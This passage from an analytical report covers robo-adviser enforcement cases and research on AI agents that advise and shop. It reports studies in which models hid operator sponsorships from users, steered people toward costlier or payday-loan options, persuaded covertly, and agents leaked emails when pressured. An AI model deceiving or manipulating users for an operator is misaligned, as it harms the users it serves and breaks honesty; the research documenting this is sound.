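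The SEC's staff followed in February 2017 with guidance on disclosure, suitability and compliance, and a bulletin for investors (SEC, 2017). The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that the staff treated robo-advisers as fiduciaries under the 1940 Act. The staff told firms to be very clear about how their algorithms choose portfolios and to consider whether their questionnaires collected enough information, but issued no new rules, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017). The SEC also included robo-advisers in its published examination priorities for 2017 and 2018, according to IA Watch's *Enforcement Cases Against Robo advisers Illustrate Continued Focus on Model* (2019).

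The firms that were already misleading clients were slow to stop after the guidance came out. Schwab had been misdescribing the cash in its portfolios for almost two years by then, and continued for another 21 months. Betterment had advertised daily account scans for 13 months while scanning only every other day, and some of its marketing stayed wrong for another 26 months. However, Betterment adopted its policy on algorithm changes five months after the guidance, perhaps because of it.

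The FCA looked more closely at individual firms. It reviewed seven that managed portfolios online, over half of the British firms in that market, and three that gave one-off automated advice. FCA's *Automated investment services*, which sets out the findings, describes these problems:

- Most of the seven managers had unclear disclosures about their service and fees. Some compared their fees with those of a different kind of service without explaining the difference.
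- Many did not properly evaluate clients' knowledge, objectives or capacity for loss. Some never asked about knowledge and experience because they thought their service suited everyone.
- Most could not show that their information about existing clients was adequate and up to date.
- Some of the automated advice services did not ask enough about debts and other outgoings, and some let clients disregard the advice without any warning.

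The third finding is the most worrying, because a robo-adviser keeps trading on old answers after a client's circumstances change. Not asking clients about their experience probably did less harm, since portfolio theory gives little reason to use the answers.

The FCA sent each firm a feedback letter and reported that many had made significant changes as a result. It took no formal action. The FCA confirmed in a reply to an information request, *Freedom of Information* (2019), that its enforcement staff had visited none of the online portfolio managers between May 2018 and January 3, 2019. It had opened no enforcement investigations into them and refused no applications to enter the market.

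Letters can produce changes within months, much faster than a legal case. But the public doesn't learn which firms had the problems, so a client of one of the seven could not tell whether their portfolio was based on outdated information.

### What American examiners found in 2021

On November 9, 2021, the SEC's examiners published a risk alert, a summary of common problems, after examining a varied group of firms that gave automated advice. The most detailed account is *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), by Dechert, a law firm that advises investment companies. The examiners gave no exact percentages. Nearly all the firms received a deficiency letter, and most had inadequate compliance programs. More than half had problems with their advertising, and more than half had contract terms that limited the firm's liability in ways that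 could conflict with its fiduciary duty.

Deficiency letters are also common after examinations of ordinary advisers, so the specific problems are more informative than the fact that nearly all the firms received one. Many firms did not test whether their software's advice matched clients' objectives. Some relied on questionnaires that collected only a few data points, and some had no procedures for checking that the algorithm performed as intended or that rebalancing happened as they had told clients it would. Firms that rented their software from another company often had no procedures for checking that company's work.

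Some firms did better, testing their algorithms at least quarterly, and several involved portfolio managers, compliance staff or auditors as well as the programmers. Most restricted who could change the code and told compliance staff in advance about substantial changes. Firms with effective compliance programs had no deficiencies in portfolio management, and rarely any in marketing. This doesn't prove that the programs prevented problems, because a well-run firm might do well in all three areas, but regular testing could have caught Betterment's coding errors.

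The examiners also found problems with registration. A small adviser can register with the SEC instead of the states if it gives its advice through an interactive website. Nearly half the firms that relied on this exemption were not eligible for it, according to Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021). Some had no interactive website, and others had staff who could advise clients directly.

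### Three cases and their delays

The table lists the SEC's cases against Wealthfront over its promise to avoid wash sales, Schwab over the cash in its portfolios, and Betterment over its tax-loss harvesting.

| | Wealthfront | Schwab | Betterment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct began | October 2012 | March 2015 | January 2016 |
| Conduct ended | May 2016 | November 2018 | April 2019 |
| Detected | Date not public | Before November 2018 | June 2018 and January 2019 (coding errors) |
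| Who detected it | Not public; SEC examiners assisted the case | SEC examiners | A client and an outside adviser (coding errors); an SEC examination led to the wider case |
| Sanctioned | December 2018 | June 2022 | April 2023 |
| Time from start to sanction | 6 years 2 months | 7 years 3 months | 7 years 3 months |
| Payment | $250,000 penalty | $135 million penalty, plus about $52 million in repaid gains and interest | $9 million penalty |

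Betterment's dates are for the change in scanning, but one of its coding errors began two months earlier. The SEC credited its examiners with starting the Betterment investigation (SEC, 2023) and with contributing to the Schwab case. No published account credits a firm's own controls with finding the original fault. Before Schwab's service opened, journalists had criticized its use of cash, but they could not see how management had set the amount.

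In all three cases, the conduct lasted between three and four years. The table can only include faults that someone found, so others may have lasted longer. The sanctions came two and a half to four years after the conduct ended. Clients were no longer losing money by then, so this delay mostly affected compensation, but it also kept other firms from learning from the case. Betterment clarified one of its disclosures the month after the Wealthfront order and dropped most of its remaining claims about daily scans within about four months. The order may have prompted these changes, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

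The SEC settled with another robo-adviser on the same day as Wealthfront, after a shorter delay. From 2016 until April 2017, a small New York firm called Hedgeable advertised its clients' returns against those of two rivals. According to the SEC (2018), the comparison used less than 4 percent of Hedgeable's accounts, which had earned higher than average returns. Hedgeable paid $80,000 about 20 months after it stopped advertising the comparison. Its misleading claims were public, on its website and social media, which probably made the case easier than one about software.

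The penalties varied widely in relation to the firms' income. Wealthfront managed over $11 billion in 2018 and charged 0.25 percent, or roughly $27 million a year, so its penalty equaled three or four days of fees. Schwab paid $187 million, about four times the $46 million it had earned from the cash. On those sums alone, a firm would still expect to come out ahead if it put the chance of getting caught below about one in four. This calculation leaves out the damage to its reputation and the customers whom a free service attracted.

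### Clients in court

Lauren Barbiero and two other Schwab clients sued the company in September 2021, claiming that the cash had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains, according to InvestmentNews' *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser* (2022). A federal judge in California dismissed the suit on June 7, 2022, and the SEC announced its settlement six days later (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

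The clients lost because of the kind of claim they brought, and no court decided whether the cash was excessive. They had sued under state law as a class, with a few people representing everyone in the same position. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 blocks most such suits that allege deception in connection with buying or selling widely traded securities.

The clients argued that the Act did not cover their case because any deception had not affected a decision to trade such securities. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023). It reasoned that funds were the only alternative to cash in these accounts, so a complaint about too much cash was a complaint that Schwab should have traded the funds differently. It also held that deception was central to the claim, even though some of the clients' legal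 grounds did not require it. The ruling does not bind later courts.

The clients' objection to how Schwab had designed the portfolios therefore counted in law as an objection to what Schwab had told them, which they could not pursue as a state-law class. They could still sue individually, but a client who lost $125 a year on a $50,000 account would spend far more than that on a lawyer. The SEC's settlement recovered money for clients that the class action could not, although $187 million was little more than a third of the loss they had claimed.

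Contract terms can also discourage clients from suing. Betterment's 2018 clause on tax-loss harvesting disclaimed any promise about how often it would harvest and any liability for losses it missed. Until March 2023, its contract also let the company change the terms without telling clients in advance, leaving them to check the website for changes.

### Whether fiduciary law was enough

The case for relying on existing law is that its general duties still apply when technology changes, and it worked for robo-advisers without a new statute. The SEC applied a 1940 act to them and reached settlements with three of the best-known firms. "Robo-advisers have the same obligations as all investment advisers," Antonia Apps, the head of the SEC's New York office, said in the Betterment announcement. The FCA also held that its suitability rules applied equally to robo-advisers.

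The law also covers omissions and inadequate procedures. The SEC treated Betterment's failure to tell clients about contract changes as a breach of fiduciary duty. A separate rule requires advisers to have written procedures designed to prevent violations, and the SEC found that all three firms had broken it. Examiners can use that rule against a firm that never tests its algorithm, without having to prove that any client lost money.

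Every public case involved a difference between what a firm said and what it did. A false statement is comparatively easy to prove, because an investigator can compare the brochure with a description of the software. Proving that a portfolio is badly designed requires a standard for a good one, and few portfolios are clearly wrong when seven tools can put anywhere from 51 to 90 percent of the same person's money in stocks. Schwab had to adopt its consultant's recommendations, as LexBlog noted, but it could keep holding cash in clients' portfolios.

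Punishing false statements also gives firms a reason to promise less. In April 2019, Betterment went back to scanning accounts daily but did not restore the word "daily" to its disclosures. The service had improved, but clients were told less about it, and they would have had no grounds for complaint if Betterment had made the scans less frequent again.

Dechert makes a different criticism, arguing that fiduciary law developed around human trustworthiness and fits software badly. Applying one rule consistently to every client is the main strength of automation, but regulators have tended to treat it as a failure to give individual advice. Fund law adds to the difficulty, because a program that gives thousands of clients nearly the same portfolio may legally count as an investment fund and have to register as one. To avoid that, firms usually rely on an exemption that requires them to treat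 clients individually and let them impose reasonable restrictions. Examiners found that some firms didn't know their programs might count as funds, and that others discouraged restrictions with unexplained warnings.

Dechert is persuasive about the awkward fit. It is less persuasive in claiming that the SEC expects more coordination between compliance staff and programmers than is practical yet. Some of the firms examined already tested their algorithms every quarter with several teams, and Betterment had introduced yearly joint reviews by compliance staff and engineers in April 2021, months before the alert.

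The American duty is broad enough to cover bad design, but the SEC has enforced it mainly in private. The 2021 examiners used deficiency letters to criticize untested advice and thin questionnaires as possible failures of care. The public penalties were for misleading clients or for poor compliance procedures. Three cases are too few to show that this will always be so, but other firms learned much more about the consequences of misleading clients than about the consequences of giving them poor portfolios.

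### The rules at the end of 2026

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have gone further by stopping brokers and advisers from using predictive analytics, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) summarizes the proposal, which covered the conflict itself as well as its disclosure. The SEC withdrew it and 13 other proposals on June 12, 2025. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), any future action would need a new proposal. American robo-advisers therefore still work under the general duties of the 1940 Act, with no specific federal rule on how their algorithms may handle conflicts of interest.

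In March 2024, the SEC tightened the exemption that so many firms had wrongly claimed, and the changes took full effect a year later (SEC, 2024). A firm that relies on the exemption must now have a working interactive website at all times, use it to advise more than one client, and give all its advice through it. The old version had allowed advice by other means to fewer than 15 clients a year. Firms that no longer qualified, and had no other basis for SEC registration, had to move to state registration by June 29, 2025. The change settles who supervises a small online adviser, but does not affect how good its advice must be.

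In the EU, the main law is MiFID II, a directive on investment services in force since January 2018. A firm must learn enough about a client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives to give suitable advice or make suitable trades, whether a person or a program does the work. The European Securities and Markets Authority publishes guidelines on how to do this. These rules address the quality of advice more directly than a disclosure rule does, but judging by the German questionnaires, many of the questions firms ask as a result seem to have little effect on the portfolio.

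The UK has kept its own version of the suitability rules and is considering how far its framework can cover AI. The FCA's board expected people to let AI systems carry out transactions within agreed limits, so it asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. The FCA published his report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on July 6, 2026. Research for the FCA found that a fifth of British adults, about 11 million people, were likely to use AI that acts on its own within preset goals, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

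According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, Mills concluded that the existing framework was broadly sound but would come under strain as AI gains autonomy. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says two main parts will stay as they are: the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work toward good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable. Of these rules, the Consumer Duty comes closest to a test of design, since a firm can breach it while describing its product accurately. The FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice in 2026 and, within three to six months of the report, to review which activities need its authorization.

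Mills made seven recommendations, including that supervisors monitor autonomous systems more closely and use AI themselves. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that he also concluded that supervising one firm at a time will not be enough, because many firms will depend on the same AI systems. American examiners had found a small version of this problem in 2021, among advisers that rented their software and had no procedures for checking its supplier. A single coding error at such a supplier could affect clients of every firm that uses its software, and each firm's examiner would see only part of the damage.

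## How AI agents elicit wishes, recommend and act

Mills expected many financial firms to depend on the same AI systems, and some already do. Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, reports that M1 Advisor, an American service launched on October 6, 2026, lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among its AI suppliers in its brochure.

These companies supply language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that write a reply to whatever text they receive. A robo-adviser's software follows a formula written by the firm, so clients who give the same answers always get the same portfolio. Nobody wrote a formula for how a language model picks a portfolio, and it can answer the same question differently the next time. Researchers therefore have to run it many times to find out how it treats clients.

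### What people could use in late 2026

M1 Advisor is part of M1, an investing app with more than 300,000 clients. The registered firm behind it has 14 employees, none of whom advises clients, and nobody reviews accounts one by one. The firm uses the exemption for internet advisers that the SEC tightened in 2024. Just before the launch, it reported $1.48 billion in 11,400 accounts, an average of about $130,000 each.

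M1 Advisor has access to a client's holdings, purchase prices and cash, so a client can ask which shares to sell to cover a tax bill and compare the tax cost of each choice. A robo-adviser's questionnaire has no place for such a question. M1 Advisor cannot place trades or move money, so clients have to act on its advice themselves.

M1 charges no advisory fee through the end of 2027 and has not decided what to charge after that. It charges a platform fee of $3 a month, which it waives for clients who hold at least $10,000. For someone with $2,000, the fee comes to 1.8 percent a year. Clients must also use M1's own broker, which earns money from trading firms that handle clients' orders, from lending out securities and from clients' uninvested cash. Some of that cash goes to a bank affiliated with M1. M1 therefore earns more if clients hold more cash, as Schwab does with its free service,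 although there is no evidence that M1 Advisor's recommendations reflect this.

M1's chief executive, Brian Barnes, told Cohen that M1 is the fiduciary "whichever model is underneath" and that clients keep their usual legal remedies. M1 also warns in its disclosures that the AI may produce plausible but incorrect information, and tells clients to check any facts that matter to an investment decision, though few robo-adviser clients did this kind of checking.

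Other start-ups, including Astor and Era, offer AI advice without human advisers. Established advisers mostly use AI behind the scenes. In Burton (2026), *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails*, a Schwab executive urges them to distinguish between permissions to read, write and delete data, and to keep a person involved in every use.

General-purpose agents have broader permissions. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next request, while an agent takes a goal from the user and chooses its own steps, Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in a Stanford policy brief. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026)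 reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half.

An agent that could trade through a connected brokerage account would do much of a robo-adviser's work, but without giving clients a risk score or assigning them a portfolio. The experiments below tested language models in laboratories and simulated shops, and most of those models had successors by the end of 2026. None of the experiments tested M1 Advisor, Dots or Muse.

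### Interviews instead of questionnaires

A language model can ask follow-up questions, which might solve some of the problems with fixed forms. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* Each participant read a 150- to 200-word description of an investor and played that person in a conversation with an AI adviser. The description implied three preferences, such as regular dividends or undervalued companies, but did not list them. The AI asked questions until it had covered what it needed, which typically took about five minutes. A human financial expert interviewed nine participants under the same instructions.

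The table shows the share of preferences that each adviser recorded correctly. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Investor the participant played | Human expert | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks growth, likes healthcare | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, wants steady income | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

The human figures are rough because they come from only three conversations per investor. The AI's poor result with the risk-taker comes from 40 and is harder to dismiss. Some participants confused growth stocks with undervalued ones. Others contradicted themselves, for example by choosing an industry that rises and falls with the economy while asking for stocks that do not. In such cases the AI sometimes recorded a preference the participant had never expressed, whereas a questionnaire records the option the client chose, even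 if it asks the wrong question.

Participants then discussed four stocks with the AI, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical, 0 when there is no relation and −1 when the order is reversed. The average was 0.11 when the AI knew nothing about the investor and 0.31 when it had notes from the interview. With notes, the average was 0.48 if the interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 if it had not.

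They conclude that a misinformed adviser can direct people to the wrong stocks. However, the averages imply that only seven or eight of the 29 interviews failed, and if people had ranked the four stocks at random, the average over so few rankings would typically be about 0.2 away from zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a failed interview removes the benefit of personal advice, but weak evidence that it does harm.

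Participants thought the AI that had interview notes and the one that had none understood their needs about equally well, rating them 5.72 and 5.76 on a seven-point scale. The only clear difference in their ratings was that they thought the better-informed AI provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

A second group compared two adviser personalities. The extroverted adviser led to worse rankings than the conscientious one (0.12 against 0.26), but participants were more willing to use it again (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. This is worse than the earlier result with chatty robo-advisers, where a friendly tone made people follow advice of the same quality.

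The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even at the time, and a stronger one would probably handle contradictions better. But people's inability to judge the advice does not depend on the model's size, and a more fluent adviser might be even harder to judge.

Even a perfect interviewer would depend on what the client reports. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites an estimate by Kimball and colleagues that response errors explain more of the variation in people's answers about hypothetical gambles than true differences in risk tolerance do. It also cites Rumpf and colleagues, who compared one language model with professional and lay advisers and found its advice about three times as sensitive as theirs to a client's stated risk tolerance.

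This sensitivity can cost clients money. Suppose a careless answer moves a human adviser's recommended stock share by 5 points and the model's by 15. By the formula used earlier, a client with a γ of 6 loses about 0.02 percent a year with the human adviser and 0.17 percent with the model. If the answer is accurate, the more responsive adviser is better. The Canadian advisers who recommended much the same portfolio to everyone were not responsive enough.

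The operator of a conversational service also decides which questions to ask each person. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines whether a shopping agent could serve a sponsor this way, for example by asking about the features in which a sponsored product is strong and never mentioning price. The study uses simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how real people would respond. This resembles the worry that a robo-adviser might list the boldest answers first in its questionnaire. But an examiner can read that questionnaire, which is the same for everyone, while an agent's questions may differ in every conversation.

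### Portfolios written by a model

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested what models do with a complete set of answers. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. They gave each profile to four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4) and asked for a portfolio from a menu of 20 investments. They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, much as Scherer and Lehner had done for the German robo-advisers.

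To measure how far the advice depended on a few inputs, they added up the squares of each input's share of the total importance:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

GPT-4o's recommended share of stocks scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that one input decides everything. One input with about 88 percent of the weight would produce that score. The dominant input was usually the client's stated risk tolerance, which carried 57 to 88 percent of the weight across most of the models, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four models, spread the weight more widely.

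Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse" and argue that it falls short of the legal standard, which requires an adviser to consider all of a client's circumstances. Most of the German robo-advisers fail that test too, since they also relied mainly on risk aversion. Risk aversion is the only fact about the client in the standard formula for the stock share, so it isn't obvious how much weight the other circumstances deserve. Neglecting income is the clearest mistake, as in the earlier example of the young government employee.

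Narrow advice is harder to recognise when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a robo-adviser, because the model's explanation can mention a client's age, debts and plans even if none of these affected the portfolio. A client who reads it would reasonably believe that the advice took all of them into account.

Ross and Lo also required the models to search the web before answering. All four models then recommended better diversified portfolios, but the portfolios from the three GPT-5.4 models also became more alike. For the largest model, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical holdings. Searching seems to have led the models to recommend the same currently popular products. It also improved the largest model's written explanations, which cited current interest rates and concrete figures more often.

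The choice of model may matter more when a client says little about risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each model has its own default attitude to risk. Gemini's answers were moderately risky and very consistent, Llama's were more cautious, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied most. All three adjusted their answers, by different amounts, when the researchers described a particular kind of investor. A firm that switched model suppliers could therefore change its clients' portfolios even if it kept its instructions the same.

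Models can also favor particular investments. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) describes how a firm might ask for a portfolio built around energy companies and get advice that leans toward technology, because of a preference the model acquired in training. According to the study, models shown evidence on both sides tend to keep their original preference. The operator of a conventional robo-adviser can also skew its advice by overestimating one fund's return, but someone can find and correct that number.

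Ordinary code can fix some of these faults after the model has answered. In *BiasMix-Finance*, Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) asked three models to build portfolios from 16 exchange-traded funds for three types of investor, within limits on risk, fees and concentration. The prompts were deliberately biased to make mistakes more likely. In 67 percent of cases, the first portfolio broke at least one limit.

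A program then replaced the model's proposed weights w₀ with the nearest weights w that satisfied every limit, as measured by the distance ‖w − w₀‖. This removed all violations. The typical correction was 0.066, equivalent to moving about 4.7 percent of the money from one fund to another.

This combines a model's flexibility with a robo-adviser's reliability, and it is cheap. But it guarantees only that the portfolio obeys the limits. If management included a minimum cash share in them, as Schwab did, the program would enforce that too. It also doesn't prevent or correct wrong statements in the conversation. Cohen cites research by Saturn, a technology company that serves financial advisers, in which mainstream AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57 percent of cases.

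### When the operator has a sponsor

Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The operator of a language model can also influence its recommendations through the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether 23 models would favor a sponsor when recommending flights. Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking site and could recommend either a cheap flight or one that cost nearly twice as much, from an airline that paid the site a commission. The system prompt suggested favoring sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

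In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored flight anyway. The table shows the results of both tests for five of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when suggesting an unrequested flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
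| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favored the sponsor least but almost never told the user about the sponsorship. Across all the models, the concealment rate averaged 65 percent. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so an examiner who checked those facts, as the SEC did with robo-advisers' brochures, would have found no errors. Omitting a sponsorship might still count as deception under US consumer law.

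The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 percent of the time) than to other users (49 percent). Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one in about a fifth of trials. Schwab also held different shares of cash for different clients, but those shares depended on a risk category that clients could look up.

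Instructing a model to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often after almost any such instruction, including that one, and their rates often exceeded 90 percent. An operator that adds a sentence about loyalty to its instructions could therefore make the problem worse while believing it had solved it.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models, ten of them newer open ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average. Both teams used a language model to classify the replies, and the choice of classifier affects the rate. When Maier and colleagues had two other models classify the same replies, the rates were 65 and 71 percent.

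In one of these tests, raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made it about 80 points more likely to recommend the sponsored flight. The model seems to have followed the suggestion whenever the user could apparently afford the flight, and was not calculating how to earn the operator the most money.

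Maier and colleagues' main addition was to test what users could do about this by adding one short sentence to the user's request.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser instead | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
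| Put every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The best sentence almost eliminated the bias with little effort from the user, whereas no sentence typed into a robo-adviser could have removed the cash from a Schwab portfolio. The table was not the only cause of the improvement, because the sentence also told the model to choose the cheapest flight. That instruction works when the flights are otherwise similar and the price is visible, but the cost of Schwab's cash was not visible. Users also have to know that they need the sentence.

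Both teams found a more serious failure when a user described money trouble and the operator's instructions promoted payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 recommended a payday lender 71 percent of the time. In the tests by Maier and colleagues, two older OpenAI models mentioned one in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Newer OpenAI models did better in a less harmful case, rarely promoting a paid study service to someone whose math problem they had just solved.

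### Whether people notice

These tests measured what models recommend, not what people do with the recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalog, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored," so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20 percent of the time. The last column shows the share of the books each participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, averaged across participants, with those who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

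| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, but instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

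Position made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the sponsored share. Labels reduced that share by less than 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Hiding the chatbot's intent made its persuasion harder to detect but less effective, though its sponsored share was still well above the search engine's.

All five models persuaded people about equally well, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those two had been less inclined than most to favor the sponsor when Wu and colleagues only suggested it, but a direct order from the operator seems to override that default.

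The harm to participants was small. They could exchange their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. After learning about the promotion, about 5 percent more of them took the money. But the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others, whereas investments that pay the operator often cost the client more, so the same amount of persuasion would do more harm.

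Operators may have little reason to make sponsorship clear. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which labeling an advertisement for a product that users had asked for made them trust the AI less. If labels reduce trust in the operator without changing many choices, they protect clients poorly, as disclosure did for clients of robo-advisers.

An operator might not know that its agent is steering people. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that companies usually test a change by checking whether more customers buy. That test can't distinguish a message that leads travelers to a worse hotel with a higher commission from one that finds them a better hotel.

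### Agents that choose and buy

A shopping agent usually works for the buyer, not the shop. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store where they could change the position, price, rating and labels of eight products. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one product for a typical person.

All else equal, the agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label. The flight tests seemed to show the opposite, but there the operator that wrote the agent's instructions also had the sponsor. In the store, the agent worked for the shopper, and the sponsorship was a label on someone else's page. Who runs an agent may therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

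Newer models also made almost no mistakes when told to stay within a budget or buy a particular brand or color. They did worse when nobody told them what to prioritize. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1 percent discount in more than 63 percent of trials. These mistakes cost the shopper little, and the models made far fewer of them when the discount was 10 percent.

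Position had a larger effect. All three models preferred the top row, but they favored different columns. Allouah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product about 37 percent of the time if all eight products were identical, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Telling the agent to ignore position did not help much, and the bias remained when the agent received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

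In the Chinese robo-adviser trial, the order of the options influenced the client, and the software then treated every score alike. With a shopping agent, the order of the products influences the software itself. A fixed formula that ranked products by price and rating would give the same answer however the shop arranged its page.

Timing can matter even more than position. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents received proposals from businesses. Agents accepted the first proposal between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first in some conditions. In such a market, a business would gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price, and customers would lose the main advantage of using an agent, which is its ability to compare many offers.

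Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to shopping agents. One round of edits significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points. Robo-advisers mostly buy index funds, and a fund company could not get them to buy its funds by rewording its website.

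Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers gain information from what people tell an agent about their identity and preferences. Better elicitation may therefore also give sellers an advantage. Robo-advisers' clients never faced this problem, because an index fund has the same price for everyone.

An agent's behavior can also change without any decision by the user. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. Betterment's engineers knew when they had changed their own software, but a firm that rents its model may not know what an upgrade has changed until it tests the new version. Barnes told Cohen that M1 checks every new model for accuracy, suitability and compliance before clients see it, and monitors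 it afterwards.

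## Which safeguards from robo-advice suit AI agents

M1 tests each new model before clients see it, but the robo-adviser record gives little reason to rely on a firm's own checks. No published account of the Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment cases credits the firm's own controls with finding the original fault, and clients almost never noticed one. The number of people who might need outside safeguards is growing quickly. *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) cites a TD Bank survey in which the share of Americans using AI to help manage their money rose from 10 to 55 percent in a year. Lo, who studies finance at MIT, answers "no, not yet" to the question of whether language models "have our back".

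### Which findings carry over

Some robo-adviser findings depend on features that AI agents lack.

| | Robo-adviser | AI agent | Finding that depends on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Buys and sells a short list of funds | Whatever the connected accounts allow | Mistakes cost clients little |
| Behavior | Follows rules that staff wrote | Learned in training, and can vary between attempts | Auditors can map the advice |
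| Operator | Registered and open to examination | Often has no financial license | Examiners can uncover faults |
| Counterparties | Fund companies and brokers, which cannot talk to the software | Sellers, websites and other agents | Outsiders cannot steer the software |
| Benchmark | A similar mix of index funds | Varies by task, and often missing | Researchers can measure gains and losses |

Most of the good results from robo-advice depend on the short list of actions the software can take. Clients gained because it moved them out of idle cash and single stocks, and even a badly wrong risk score left them holding index funds. An agent with access to someone's email and bank account can do far more harm and, unlike Betterment's software, can be talked into it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents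 disclosed 124 emails, including Social Security numbers and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.

The lack of a benchmark matters less for some tasks. An agent that picks a savings account is easier to judge than a robo-adviser, because anyone can look up interest rates, while a year's stock return is mostly due to chance. There is no similar test for an agent that plans a vacation or chooses a doctor.

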